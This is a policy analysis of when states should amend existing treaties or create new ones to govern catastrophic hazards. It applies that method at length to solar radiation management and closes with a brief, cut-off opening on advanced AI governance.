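Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons have to decide whether to keep working through an existing institution or build a new one. Political scientists have studied how states make this decision in fields such as trade, wine and sugar, and their theories explain past behaviour fairly well. But an analyst recommending a route for a catastrophic hazard also needs criteria, evidence on which treaties work, and a way to weigh the strength of an agreement against the likelihood of reaching it.

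### Why states usually create institutions last

Jupille, Mattli and Snidal describe four options in *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce*. States can use the institution that already deals with a subject, select one of several that could, change an existing one, or create a new one. For example, governments refer a new disease to WHO almost automatically, but they might take a North American trade dispute to either a regional body or the WTO. Revising a major treaty counts as changing an existing institution. The categories overlap in practice, as with protocols.

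Jupille and colleagues assume that governments have limited information and cannot foresee every consequence. Governments therefore start with the arrangement they have and keep it if the results are good enough. They consider riskier options only when the earlier ones clearly fail, and they take the first acceptable one, which may not be the best. If this is right, states will mostly keep using existing institutions and create new ones only rarely, usually after a breakdown or a major crisis. The founding of the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and NATO after the Second World War fits this pattern.

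Creating a new institution can also be slow. Around the middle of the nineteenth century, merchants in Egypt began calling for an international system to settle trade disputes, but the Mixed Courts of Egypt did not open until 1876, after long negotiations among the trading powers. The courts operated for more than seventy years, and by the mid-1920s they were deciding nearly 24,000 cases a year. A long delay is therefore weak evidence that a proposed institution would work badly.

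The choice also depends on which institutions already exist, as Jupille and Snidal explained in *The Choice of International Institutions* (2006). States may choose different routes for two equally dangerous hazards only because one of them resembles something a treaty already covers.

### When replacement is easier than reform

A competing theory assumes that governments are well informed and consider reform and replacement at the same time. The choice then depends mainly on who can block each option. Reforming an institution normally requires a large majority or unanimity, so a few members can block it. A group that drafts a replacement elsewhere can let the others accept or reject it without renegotiating it, and needs only enough of them to join.

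European wine producers turned to a new treaty after 1997, when they could not agree on reforms to the international wine office with members that wanted much looser rules. France invited 36 of the 47 members to negotiate the treaty in June 2000, and 35 countries signed it the following April. Twelve of the old members, including the United States, did not join at first. Sugar exporters had done something similar in 1968. Amending the old sugar agreement required 75% of the votes, while the new one they wrote could take effect with 60% of exporters' votes and 50% of importers'.

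The WTO replaced the 1947 trade agreement in 1995 in much the same way. The United States, the European Community, Japan and Canada put all the results of the latest negotiations into one package and then left the old agreement. Countries that rejected the package would have lost guaranteed access to the largest markets, so many accepted rules on patents and investment that they would otherwise have refused.

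In each of these cases, states that stayed out risked losing something valuable. A state that wants to continue a dangerous activity usually loses nothing by staying out of a treaty against it, unless the drafters give it something to lose. Villalobos and Maas suggest doing this in an AI convention by making access to other states' markets depend on compliance.

The choice also depends on whether two institutions can work side by side. The mine ban could operate alongside the older convention, but two rival agreements on sugar prices would undermine each other.

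The trade case does not settle which theory is right. Governments revised the old agreement in several rounds before replacing it, as Jupille and colleagues would expect. But the revisions had also become harder to agree on, which is when the competing theory predicts replacement.

### Whether one body should be in charge

A new treaty can bring scattered rules under one body, or it can add another body to the many that already exist. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of trade, environmental and other institutions to ask which arrangement would suit AI. Most of their considerations apply to other hazards too.

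A central body tends to have more influence. For example, negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures because they feared breaching WTO rules. When nobody has authority over a whole field, institutions can work against each other, as when the ozone treaty encouraged the use of HFCs, which warmed the climate. Separate bodies also hold separate meetings and hire separate experts, and poorer states and civil society groups often cannot afford to follow them all.

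Large institutions take a long time to negotiate. Cihon and colleagues note that 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26% in 1947, while 125 countries took 91 months to agree to a 38% cut in the round that began in 1986. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the number of countries, because the later round also dealt with services, patents and investment. A central body also gives lobbyists a single target, although powerful interests can usually afford to lobby several bodies. If a prominent institution fails, governments may lose interest in better proposals, and an ineffective institution that survives can hinder those proposals.

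A central body will also find it hard to combine strict duties with wide membership. Negotiators included few legal obligations in the Paris Agreement so that the American president could join without a Senate vote. This weakened the agreement for every party, and the United States still withdrew.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. They suggest limiting this risk with periodic renegotiation or clauses that make rules expire unless states renew them. An expiry clause is risky for a catastrophic hazard, because a single unwilling state might be able to end the controls by blocking renewal. Scheduled reviews that leave the rules in force during the review would be safer.

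The need for a single authority also varies by function. Several monitoring networks can check one another's results, whereas two bodies licensing the same activity would let operators choose the more lenient one. States could therefore centralise licensing or inspection and leave monitoring and research with the organisations that already do them.

### A hazard that allows no second try

Jupille and colleagues describe what states do, without claiming that the results are the best available. Their sequence is still useful as advice because the early steps take relatively little effort and often suffice, and a government that has already tried them can better explain why it wants something more ambitious.

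But the sequence depends on governments discovering that an arrangement has failed while they can still replace it. This is realistic for trade disputes or shipping accidents, which happen often enough to reveal weak rules. If a hazard could cause a single irreversible catastrophe, however, the institutions governing it might look satisfactory until they failed, and states would be most likely to create better ones only after the catastrophe had happened.

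Analysts can keep the same sequence but use tests chosen in advance in place of the missing experience of failure. Governments can run exercises, study near misses, and set a date by which an existing body must have shown that it can do the job. For example, simulations exposed poor coordination on asteroids before any dangerous asteroid had appeared. States can also start drafting the more ambitious option before the less ambitious one has failed.

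Acting early is risky because governments may refuse to build an institution for a danger they have never seen, or may build one around the wrong danger. But Jupille and colleagues point out that states may bargain less hard when they cannot foresee who will gain from a rule. Early action helped with blinding lasers, which states banned before armies depended on them.

### Eight questions for comparing instruments

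The questions below are criteria based on these considerations. "Amendment" here includes annex changes. A protocol can fall in either column, depending on whether it relies on the parent treaty's membership and procedures.

| Question | Favours amending | Favours a new treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Does the hazard fall within the treaty's object? | Yes, or the parties would agree to extend it | The treaty deals with a different kind of activity |
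| Are the pivotal states parties? | Nearly all are | Important ones are outside and might join something else |
| What is the threshold, and who can block? | A low fixed number, a vote or tacit acceptance | A high threshold or consensus, with objectors who are not pivotal |
| Is there a working secretariat, inspectorate or fund? | Yes, with relevant skills | No, or only one that states distrust |
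| What would reopening the text put at risk? | Little, because the change can stand alone | Working rules that some parties want to weaken |
| How deep must the duties go? | They extend controls that parties already apply | They need new inspections, or concessions on several subjects |
| How fast must they bind? | Soon, and a quick procedure exists | Soon, but the treaty's own procedure is slow |
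| How often will the rules need revising? | Often, and a body can already revise them | Often, but the old treaty requires ratification each time |

Scope, membership and blocking can each rule out an instrument. The other questions help to compare the instruments that remain.

A treaty's legal scope is more flexible than it looks, because the parties can agree to widen it, as they did at Kigali. An analyst should give more weight to whether the treaty's staff already deal with the right industry and ministries. Membership can make an existing treaty look more promising than it is, because a state may have joined decades ago and ignored every amendment since. A state's record on recent amendments is therefore a better guide than its membership.

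If the objector is a pivotal state, neither route solves the problem, and the supporters have to offer that state something or wait for its government to change its mind.

An existing secretariat can save years, but only if it has spare capacity and can recruit the necessary experts. Israel observes that a treaty with a large membership can influence even states that never joined it, but reopening the treaty may weaken that influence if it leaves different parties bound by different rules.

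States often accept demanding obligations only in return for concessions on other issues. An amendment to a narrow treaty gives negotiators little to exchange, whereas a new treaty can combine limits on an activity with money, technology or access to markets. But one unresolved exchange can delay the rest of the treaty, as the annex on sharing pathogens has delayed the pandemic agreement.

Estimates of speed should include the time spent negotiating, which for the Kigali Amendment was much longer than the wait for entry into force.

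How often a treaty will need revising may determine how much power states give to a common body. Meyer contrasts treaties that work like contracts, binding only states that individually consent, with rules made by collective bodies. If a technology changes every year, a contract-like treaty that needs new ratifications for each revision will always be out of date. But some governments will not let an international body change their obligations, so drafters may have to let it revise only technical thresholds and lists.

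### What research says about treaties' effects

A quick route to a treaty is of little use if the treaty does not change what states do. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest attempt to measure whether treaties have the effects they were meant to have. According to Hoffman's summary for Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, the team worked for ten years, searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records. They found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties and combined the results of the 82 stronger ones in a meta-analysis.

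The studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour. To compare them, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which divides the estimated effect by its margin of uncertainty. But a small effect in a very large dataset can score higher than a large effect measured imprecisely, so the results are better evidence of whether treaties had a detectable effect than of how much good they did.

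The team published its protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, in advance. The protocol listed comparisons by policy area, enforcement and number of parties, which reduces the risk that the researchers chose them after seeing the data.

Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* explains the findings for policymakers. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable benefit overall. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, as its adoption was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing that they will face few consequences for breaching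 them.

The team looked at four features that drafters can choose for treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from treaty bodies, was associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that such treaties are probably not worth the effort without enforcement.

The evidence does not fully support this recommendation. States choose which treaties will have sanctions, and they may accept sanctions mainly in treaties they already intend to comply with. Adding the same sanctions to another treaty might therefore achieve less, or lead important states to stay out.

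The findings transfer poorly to rare catastrophes for a more basic reason. Suppose a treaty cuts the annual chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of avoiding one for 30 years would be about 74% without the treaty and 86% with it. We would therefore learn very little about whether the treaty worked from 30 years without a catastrophe, even though halving the risk would be an enormous benefit.

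Researchers also need non-members to compare with members, and a treaty that nearly every state has joined leaves few. An average for a whole policy area can hide an exception such as the ozone treaties. When the first serious breach could be catastrophic, penalties are less useful, and oversight and transparency may be worth more than the meta-analysis suggests because early detection gives other states time to intervene.

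More recent research on war is also more favourable to treaties. Eslava, Esteves and Rohner (2025) studied the years from 1850 to 2014 and found that surges in treaty-making protected small countries from wars with greater powers. To separate the effect of treaties from that of the good relations that often produce them, they used worldwide shifts in treaty-making that affected some countries more than others. Their result concerns the frequency of treaties in general, so it does not show that any particular security treaty worked.

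The meta-analysis still gives reason for caution about treaties that rely on reporting and review, as many do, because there is little evidence that these are enough by themselves. Anyone who expects a treaty to prevent most of the harm should be able to say what a violator would lose, or who would stop the violation in time.

Poirier and Hoffman also report that studies found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from later legal steps. In his summary for Democracy Without Borders, Hoffman says the effects were much smaller at ratification and absent at entry into force. Governments may change their behaviour once they have publicly committed to a treaty, or they may sign only after deciding to change. If the first explanation is right, some of a treaty's benefits come years before it is legally binding.

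### A numerical example

A rough calculation can show which estimates the choice depends on. The example below is this reference's own illustration, and all its inputs are invented. It uses the formula:

value = chance of conclusion × share of the activity covered × share of harm prevented × years in force

"Conclusion" here includes entry into force. The third input is the share of harm the agreement prevents within the activity it covers. The score is in years of full protection, so a score of 1 equals one year in which the agreement prevents all the harm.

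| | Amendment | New treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of conclusion | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Share of the activity covered | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Share of harm prevented | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Years until entry into force | 6 | 8 |
| Value over 15 years | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 9 ≈ 1.2 | 0.25 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 7 ≈ 0.86 |
| Value over 10 years | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 4 = 0.54 | 0.25 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 2 ≈ 0.25 |

The amendment ranks higher over both 10 and 15 years, although the new treaty would prevent far more harm if states concluded it. The 15-year ranking is fragile, however. The new treaty ranks higher if its chance of conclusion exceeds about 0.35, and experts' estimates of that chance could easily differ by enough to reverse the ranking. It also ranks higher if the amendment covers less than about 64% of the activity, which could happen if one large state refused to accept the amendment. Over 10 years, the new treaty would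 need a chance of conclusion above 0.55 to rank higher, so a short deadline strongly favours the amendment, which is quicker.

Both scores are also low. Fifteen years of complete protection would score 15, so the amendment scores about 8% of the maximum and the new treaty about 6%. With inputs like these, what governments do before either agreement takes effect could matter more than which one they choose.

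The formula scores each route alone, but states can combine them. If success on one route does not affect the other, and the new treaty's rules replace the amendment's once both are in force, then pursuing both from the start would score about 1.8 over 15 years. Under the same assumptions, trying the amendment first, and turning to a new treaty only if the amendment had failed after six years, would score about 1.3. In that sequence, the new treaty would not take effect until year 14, so most of its value over the 15 years would be lost.

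Running two negotiations can also divide political attention and skilled diplomats between them. In this example, pursuing both is still better than pursuing the amendment alone unless it cuts each route's chance of success by more than about 37%. That could happen if the same few officials had to handle both negotiations, or if opponents used one as an excuse to delay the other.

The most serious omission is the harm that a single state outside the agreement can cause. The formula assumes that covering 90% of the activity brings 90% of the possible benefit. That is reasonable when the danger comes from many separate accidents, but badly wrong if one such state could cause the whole catastrophe or if companies would move their work there.

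For such a hazard, the analyst should replace the share of the activity covered with the chance that the agreement binds every state that could cause the catastrophe. Suppose that chance is 0.1 for the amendment and 0.3 for the new treaty, because the treaty offers the reluctant states something in return. The new treaty then leads over 15 years by about 0.37 to 0.14.

### A decision procedure

The estimates are too uncertain for a formula to make the decision, but it can form part of an orderly procedure:

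1. Set the date by which the rule needs to bind, and record the evidence for that date.
2. List specific instruments, such as a protocol to a named treaty with a threshold of twenty ratifications.
3. Remove any instrument that the pivotal states could not or would not join, and note what might change their position.
4. Ask several people to estimate the inputs separately, as ranges, and find out which disagreements would change the ranking.
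5. Choose a leading route, and start a second one as well unless it would seriously damage the first.
6. Decide which measures will apply until the agreement takes effect.
7. Set a date and conditions for changing course.

If no instrument passes the third step, more drafting alone is unlikely to help. Governments would do better to improve monitoring and emergency response, and to find out what would persuade the states that refuse.

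Pursuing both routes works best when each covers different tasks. States can give the existing body what it can handle soon, such as reporting or an emergency alert, and leave inspections or limits to a new treaty. WHO's members divided their work on pandemics in roughly this way. The main danger is that opponents of a strong treaty will offer the amendment as a substitute. The treaty's supporters can reduce that risk by fixing the date of the next treaty session before they adopt the amendment, and by stating in the amendment that it does not settle the remaining questions.

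Interim measures should begin with what the pivotal states can do under their own laws, such as licensing the activity, requiring companies to report it, or pausing its most dangerous forms. A conference of the parties can adopt a common standard, and states can apply the most urgent parts of a new treaty provisionally. Leaders could also announce national measures when they sign, since a public commitment may change behaviour before ratification.

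An interim arrangement that satisfies governments can remove the pressure for a binding one, as may have happened with ocean fertilization under the London Protocol. Governments can guard against this by reviewing the arrangement on a fixed date and asking each state to report its progress towards ratification. The existing restrictions should continue during the review so that a disagreement does not leave the activity uncontrolled.

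Governments should agree on the conditions for changing course before the talks begin, when nobody has years of work to defend. They might decide to move to another forum if two sessions pass without an agreed text, or to revise the terms if no pivotal state has ratified within three years. Publishing a deadline, as Canada did for the mine ban, can also help, because stalling states then know that the others may go ahead without them. If the stalling states are pivotal, supporters should decide by that deadline what they could offer them.

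## Applying the method to solar radiation management

The most studied way to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would release fine particles, or gases that form particles, about 20 km above the ground to reflect a little sunlight back into space. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, the world cooled by about half a degree for a year or two. POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing from the UK Parliament's science office, describes injection as cheaper, technically easier and better understood than other techniques, such as brightening clouds over the sea.

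Interest in solar radiation management has grown as emissions cuts have fallen behind. By 2025 the Earth had warmed by 1.4°C, and *Solar Radiation Management*, a memo from the French policy institute Ifri, cites a UN forecast that warming could peak between 2.2 and 3.6°C this century.

Injection is cheap only compared with the damage from climate change. No existing aircraft can carry the required loads to the necessary height, and a country would have to keep a fleet flying for decades. The aviation specialist Wake Smith estimated in 2020 that this would cost about $18 billion a year for each degree of cooling. A few large economies could pay that, but most states and nearly all companies could not. *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (Salata Institute, Harvard, 2026) likewise reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature.

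The list of pivotal states is therefore probably short. It would include the United States and China, and perhaps India, Russia and the larger European economies. These states could not easily hide a full deployment, because other states would see the aircraft, and satellites would detect the particles.

### How deliberate cooling could lead to catastrophe

Analysts worry most about termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow if injection stopped suddenly. The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so someone has to keep replacing them. They only mask the effect of greenhouse gases, which remain in the atmosphere. If injection ended after masking a degree of warming, most of that degree would probably return within a decade or two. Warming would be several times faster than it is now, and farmers and ecosystems would have little time to adjust.

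A short interruption would do much less harm, because the particles last for months and another state might take over the flights. A long one would probably happen only after something like a major war or an economic collapse, so the world would face rapid warming on top of another disaster. Nobody can estimate with much confidence whether this could kill a tenth of humanity, because that depends on how much warming the particles had been masking and how well food systems were still working.

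Wiener, Felgenhauer and Borsuk (2025), in *Multi-Risk Governance of Solar Radiation Modification*, list further dangers. Injection could change regional climates, cause acid deposition, slow the recovery of the ozone layer and alter the light that plants receive. Countries could also come into conflict over the right temperature, or over who controls it. Many people also fear that governments would cut emissions less if they expected SRM to protect them. The research on this is mixed, and many studies find no effect or the opposite effect.

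### Weighing SRM against climate change

Deciding whether to use SRM requires weighing its dangers against those of warming. Wiener and colleagues propose that analysts set out all the good and bad effects of each climate policy, including emissions cuts, adaptation and SRM, on both climate and other risks. The analysts would then estimate these effects, compare the totals, and look for a policy that reduces several risks at once.

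A 2024 study by Harding and colleagues, which they cite, illustrates such a comparison. It modelled a world in 2080 in which injection had reduced warming from 2.5°C above pre-industrial levels to 1.5°C. The cooling prevented about 400,000 temperature-related deaths a year, while ozone loss and acid deposition caused about 26,000. On these figures the benefit is more than ten times the harm, but the study did not quantify other effects of injection. Annual averages are also a poor guide to termination shock or war, which may be unlikely in any one year but could outweigh decades of benefit.

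The comparison also shows why the choice of institution matters. A body set up to protect the ozone layer would count the deaths from extra ultraviolet light, and one set up to reduce air pollution would count those from acid deposition, but neither has a mandate to count the heat deaths that injection prevents. If a treaty divided the problem among such bodies, they could reject a policy that saved lives overall, or miss a danger outside all their mandates.

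### The treaties that come closest

The 1976 convention on environmental modification (ENMOD) is the treaty most directly concerned with deliberate changes to the environment. States wrote it after the United States tried to use weather as a weapon in the Vietnam War. It bans military or other hostile use of techniques that modify the environment. Rhodes and Kemp think it helped discourage weather-modification research, which had declined sharply in the United States by 1979.

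The same convention is favorable to civilian SRM. Its preamble states that peaceful use of these techniques "could improve the interrelationship of man and nature", and its articles protect such use. Wiener and colleagues suggest that one might read "hostile" to include reckless disregard of harm to others. But a government trying to cool the planet could easily answer by citing the convention's text, so this reading fails the first test for relying on interpretation.

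The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity have addressed the subject more directly. In 2010 they invited governments to ensure that no climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until it has an adequate scientific basis and governments have considered the risks. They exempted small-scale research in controlled settings. In 2016 they reaffirmed the decision and called for more research.

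In *Solar radiation management*, a history of the subject from 2006 to 2024, Jinnah and Dove (2025) argue that the 2010 decision, which campaigners often call a moratorium, is not one, because the parties are only "invited" to comply, whereas a binding rule would have used "shall". The decision also does not cover experiments too small to affect biodiversity. It does not apply to the United States, a centre of SRM research, which has never joined the convention.

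The 1985 ozone convention may offer more than either of these. It obliges its parties to control activities that are likely to cause harm by changing the ozone layer, and sulphate particles could cause such harm. Scientists working for the ozone treaties devoted a chapter of their 2022 assessment to stratospheric injection. However, the duty depends on damage to ozone, so a company that developed a particle harmless to ozone could argue that the duty did not apply. The Montreal Protocol's controls cover only listed substances, which do not include sulphur dioxide.

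The climate treaties contain almost nothing on SRM. Under the 1992 framework convention, states should assess the side effects of their measures against climate change, but Wiener and colleagues find no comparable requirement for SRM. The Paris Agreement's temperature goal could help a state that wanted to deploy SRM, since the state could claim to be keeping warming below the agreed limit. The 1979 convention on long-range air pollution might restrict sulphur that returns to the ground as acid rain, but its members are in Europe, North America and parts of Central Asia.

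Other rules cover only part of the problem. The London Protocol's unfinished amendment concerns the sea, and the Outer Space Treaty would apply only to a sunshade in orbit. The customary duty to prevent cross-border harm applies to every state, but Rhodes and Kemp doubt that it would deter deployment or even a small field test.

No treaty requires permission for peaceful aerosol injection, and no body has a mandate to watch for preparations, enforce rules or decide what should happen if a deployment stops. States could fill some of these gaps without a treaty, but only new binding law could prohibit or license deployment.

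### Whether SRM is ungoverned

Rhodes and Kemp concluded in 2019 that almost no SRM activity was subject to binding international law. Jinnah and Dove object to the common description of SRM as ungoverned and call the governance landscape "quite rich". These accounts are nearly compatible, because Jinnah and Dove count as governance anything that guides behaviour on matters of public interest, including private and voluntary measures.

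Jinnah and Dove's timeline of about 30 milestones includes scientific assessments, ethical principles, university experiments, a charity's research fund and an open letter, but no binding international rule on SRM. Its clearest examples of binding law are domestic, such as a 2024 Tennessee statute that bans releasing substances into the air to affect temperature or weather. Jinnah and Dove also agree that governance remains fragmented, weak and reactive, and that no existing organisation appears able to manage all the risks.

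Unlike a list of treaties, the broader definition includes public opposition and informal oversight, which have repeatedly stopped outdoor experiments. A British team cancelled a test of a balloon and hose after disputes over issues including a patent and the quality of public consultation. Harvard ended its planned stratospheric experiment in March 2024, and a few months later the city council of Alameda, California, voted to stop a cloud-brightening test that researchers had begun without first telling residents.

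These cases are good evidence that soft rules can restrain universities, which depend on public funding and reputation. They are much weaker evidence that such rules would restrain a government that believes it needs SRM to prevent heat deaths, or a company whose investors expect a return. An analyst can reasonably call SRM governed when assessing research ethics, but should not when assessing how to prevent unilateral deployment.

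### Two failed attempts at the UN Environment Assembly

States have tried twice to start a global process at the UN Environment Assembly, which includes every UN member and adopts non-binding resolutions. In 2019 Switzerland and ten other countries proposed only that the UN assess the technologies, their risks and benefits, and the options for governing them. Governments disagreed about what rules already existed and how to apply the precautionary principle, and the sponsors withdrew the text before a vote.

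Switzerland tried again in 2024 with Guinea, Senegal, Monaco, Georgia and Israel. The African Group, represented by Djibouti, said SRM could pose "severe and maybe even existential risks" and would weaken the will to cut emissions. Negotiators reduced the proposal to a report on how to create a public collection of existing information. Even this failed, according to Jinnah and Dove, because governments could not agree which institutions should take part or whether to study benefits alongside risks.

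The UN Environment Programme, which the Assembly governs, has since concluded in a working paper that present science does not support SRM as a viable response to climate change. The paper is quoted in *A Fringe Climate Solution Moves Into the Mainstream*, a newsletter article by mirandacgreen. A working paper cannot replace the mandate that governments failed to agree on.

Judging by the Assembly's record, even a non-binding first step may be difficult. Many governments evidently thought that a shared assessment would make deployment more acceptable, so they treated a request for information as a policy decision.

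### The campaign for non-use

In 2022 a group of mostly European scholars proposed an international non-use agreement. It would commit governments not to fund SRM, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents, deploy the technology, or support it as a policy option in international institutions, including in assessments by the UN's climate science panel. More than 500 people have signed the accompanying letter.

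African environment ministers called for a non-use agreement in August 2023, and the European Parliament mentioned the idea in a resolution that November. At the 2024 Assembly, African countries, Brazil, Pakistan and Fiji supported such an agreement and the United States opposed it. Mexico took a slightly different position. It had announced a ban on large-scale solar geoengineering in 2023, after an American start-up released material there, and in 2024 it condemned experiments carried out without the consent of states and local communities. Jinnah and Dove infer that Mexico might accept SRM if those affected agreed to it.

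Critics object mainly to the limits on funding and assessment. If governments stopped studying SRM, they would know less about it when another state threatened to use it. The campaign replies that research programmes create experts, companies and officials with an interest in continuing, which makes deployment more likely. Both effects are plausible. A ban on deployment alone would let governments keep studying SRM, but it would do little to reassure those who fear that research leads to deployment.

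### Companies and research programmes in 2025 and 2026

Private money has recently become important in SRM research. POST puts worldwide funding for this research from 2007 to 2025 at around $340 million, about half of it public. In 2025 alone, companies and philanthropists provided more than $60 million. Stardust Solutions, a company based in Israel, wants to develop particles and equipment for a future deployment. Its governance consultant, a former UN official, recommended that it consider making its intellectual property freely available worldwide, but by early 2025 the company had not said it would.

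Make Sunsets, the American start-up whose releases angered Mexico, works on such a tiny scale that its activities matter more as a test of whether governments can respond to a private operator than as a danger to the climate. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that researchers, advocates and funders met privately in Iceland in November 2026.

The British government opposes deployment, but its research agency ARIA is funding five small outdoor experiments. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026), an analysis for Carnegie Europe, argues that states and companies increasingly appear to be pursuing geoengineering for strategic advantage. If this is right, governments may soon become less willing to accept limits, as happened with autonomous weapons. No state depends on SRM yet, so a state that accepted a ban on deployment would give up only a future option.

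### Comparing the candidates

The criteria quickly rule out some treaties. The table shows whether the United States, China, India and Russia are members of each treaty, since each country could probably afford a deployment.

| Instrument | Are the four states parties? | How states could add a binding rule | Who could monitor it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental modification convention | Yes | An amendment accepted by a majority of parties, binding only those that accept | No secretariat or scientific body |
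| Biodiversity convention | All except the United States | A protocol, open only to the convention's parties | A secretariat and advisers with little expertise on the stratosphere |
| Ozone convention | Yes | A protocol with its own threshold | Scientists who already assess the stratosphere |
| Climate convention | The United States announced in January 2026 that it would leave | A protocol, in practice by consensus | A reporting system designed for emissions |
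| Air pollution convention | Only the United States and Russia | A protocol or amendment adopted by consensus | A European monitoring network |
| New treaty | Depends on its terms | Rules that the drafters choose | Nobody, until states create or appoint a body |

The ozone convention does best on membership and expertise, but the right instrument also depends on which policy governments want. Wiener and colleagues describe policies ranging from a ban on all research and deployment to no restrictions, with various kinds of moratorium and liability in between.

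### A permanent ban

Supporters of a ban have many allies in the biodiversity convention and could try to turn the 2010 decision into a protocol. One problem is delay, because the parties met in October 2026 and will not meet again until 2028, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). The larger problem is that the United States could not join the protocol because it is not a party to the convention. Amending the environmental modification convention would avoid this problem, but the parties would have to reverse its protection of peaceful uses and build institutions that it lacks.

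The criteria therefore favour a new treaty open to all states. At first it would probably bind mainly countries with no plans to deploy, much as the treaty banning nuclear weapons does. It could still make deployment harder, because cooling the planet fairly evenly requires injection in both hemispheres, and members could refuse to let a deploying state use their airfields or airspace. A great power with overseas bases could work around such refusals, so the treaty would hinder deployment more than prevent it.

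Drafters would also have to decide whether to ban research. According to POST, small outdoor experiments may release as little as a kilogram of material, an amount no satellite would detect. Other states could verify a ban on deployment far more easily than a ban on experiments or computer modelling.

### A temporary moratorium

A moratorium would allow research but block deployment until governments knew enough to decide. In 2024, two advisory groups to the European Commission recommended one for Europe, with regular reviews and an exemption for responsible outdoor research. They also urged the EU to seek a treaty on deployment.

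For this aim, the criteria favour a protocol to the ozone convention. All the pivotal states are already parties, and a protocol could enter into force after a small fixed number of ratifications. First, the parties could agree by consensus that their existing duty to protect the ozone layer covers large injections. The protocol would then set a maximum size for experiments and extend the rule to particles that do not harm ozone. This extension would go no further than the one the parties made for refrigerant gases at Kigali.

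This approach has two serious drawbacks. A protocol on the stratosphere would not naturally cover cloud brightening, so states would need another rule if the technique became practical on a large scale. And the ozone treaties have worked partly because their members trust the process, and a bitter dispute over SRM could damage that trust. If the parties refused to take up SRM, the few states able to deploy it could conclude a separate agreement, as the Arctic fishing states did. They should open it to others from the start, since the countries most vulnerable to climate change would otherwise have no say.

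Wiener and colleagues point out that governments would also have to settle who could lift a moratorium, when, and on what grounds. The Climate Overshoot Commission, a group of former leaders and officials, recommended a moratorium in 2023 without naming an institution to run it. The ozone parties could administer the moratorium, but the decision to lift it should rest on a wider assessment that includes heat deaths, food and the risk of conflict.

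### Rules for research

Governments that want only to make research safer and more open do not need a new treaty or an amendment. Most experiments take place in a single country, which can license them, require public notice and independent review, and refuse public money to projects that do not comply. The United States already requires anyone who modifies the weather to report it. In 2018, an expert group convened by the Forum for Climate Engineering Assessment concluded that a new international institution might not be needed or even possible, and urged states to use existing ones.

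International bodies could add the two measures that Wiener and colleagues recommend: a series of open assessments of the science, social effects and policy options, and a shared monitoring system. The system would be used to look for preparations as well as releases, and to help establish whether SRM had caused a later drought or storm. A coalition of willing states could begin both measures without waiting for universal agreement. The World Meteorological Organization and the ozone treaties' scientists would be sensible hosts.

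Wiener and colleagues expect these measures to appeal to both supporters and critics. That seems too optimistic about assessments, given the two failures at the Environment Assembly and the non-use campaign's opposition. Monitoring should be easier to defend, because a state that wants a ban also needs to know whether anyone is breaking it. Starting the monitoring system separately may be wise, so that it does not depend on the dispute over assessments.

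### Managed deployment

If governments ever decided to use SRM, they would need rules on how much to cool the planet, who decides, who pays, and how to treat countries that suffer harm. No existing treaty comes close to covering all this. The climate convention is the obvious place to link SRM to emissions cuts and finance, but it is poorly suited to the role because the United States is expected to leave and the parties decide by consensus. The ozone convention has the necessary membership but lacks the political mandate.

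The criteria favour a new framework convention, with its own decision-making body and protocols for the technical details. A country worried about its rainfall might accept a limited deployment in return for compensation and firm emissions cuts by others. But compensation would be hard to award, because lawyers would argue for years over whether SRM or ordinary weather had caused a particular drought. Wiener and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might lead such a regime if the two countries could agree, but also warn that a central authority could concentrate power and magnify mistakes.

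A treaty on solar radiation management would be unusual because the ordinary ways of leaving or enforcing it could cause termination shock, the rapid warming that follows if a large deployment stops suddenly. A member that ran most of the flights could threaten to withdraw, and a sanction that grounded its aircraft would harm everyone. The treaty would need a long notice period, reserve aircraft in several countries, and a rule that any reduction must be gradual. A ban that enters into force after someone has begun a large deployment should likewise require a planned reduction over many years rather than an immediate stop.

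Such a convention would probably take a decade or more to negotiate. A moratorium under the ozone convention could provide that time, with monitoring from the start. Governments can also test their drafts before they need them. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) offers four scenarios set in 2036 and a guide for officials who want to find out where their arrangements would fail. Officials could usefully test a draft moratorium by asking what its members would do if one of them announced, after a deadly heatwave, that it would begin injection within a year.

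## Applying the method to advanced AI

In 2019 Rhodes and Kemp found that the development of human-level AI had no direct international governance. Since then governments have written a treaty that is not yet in force, set up a scientific panel and a discussion forum at the UN, and agreed on a channel between Washington and Beijing for reporting incidents, but they have not given any international body the power to inspect or stop a dangerous AI project.

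The two main fears are that someone will use an AI system to build a biological weapon or attack vital infrastructure, and that people will lose control of a system that acts on its own. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, note that experts disagree about how likely or imminent a loss of control is, although some think it could lead to human extinction. A UN scientific report of September 2026 warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm, according to Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*

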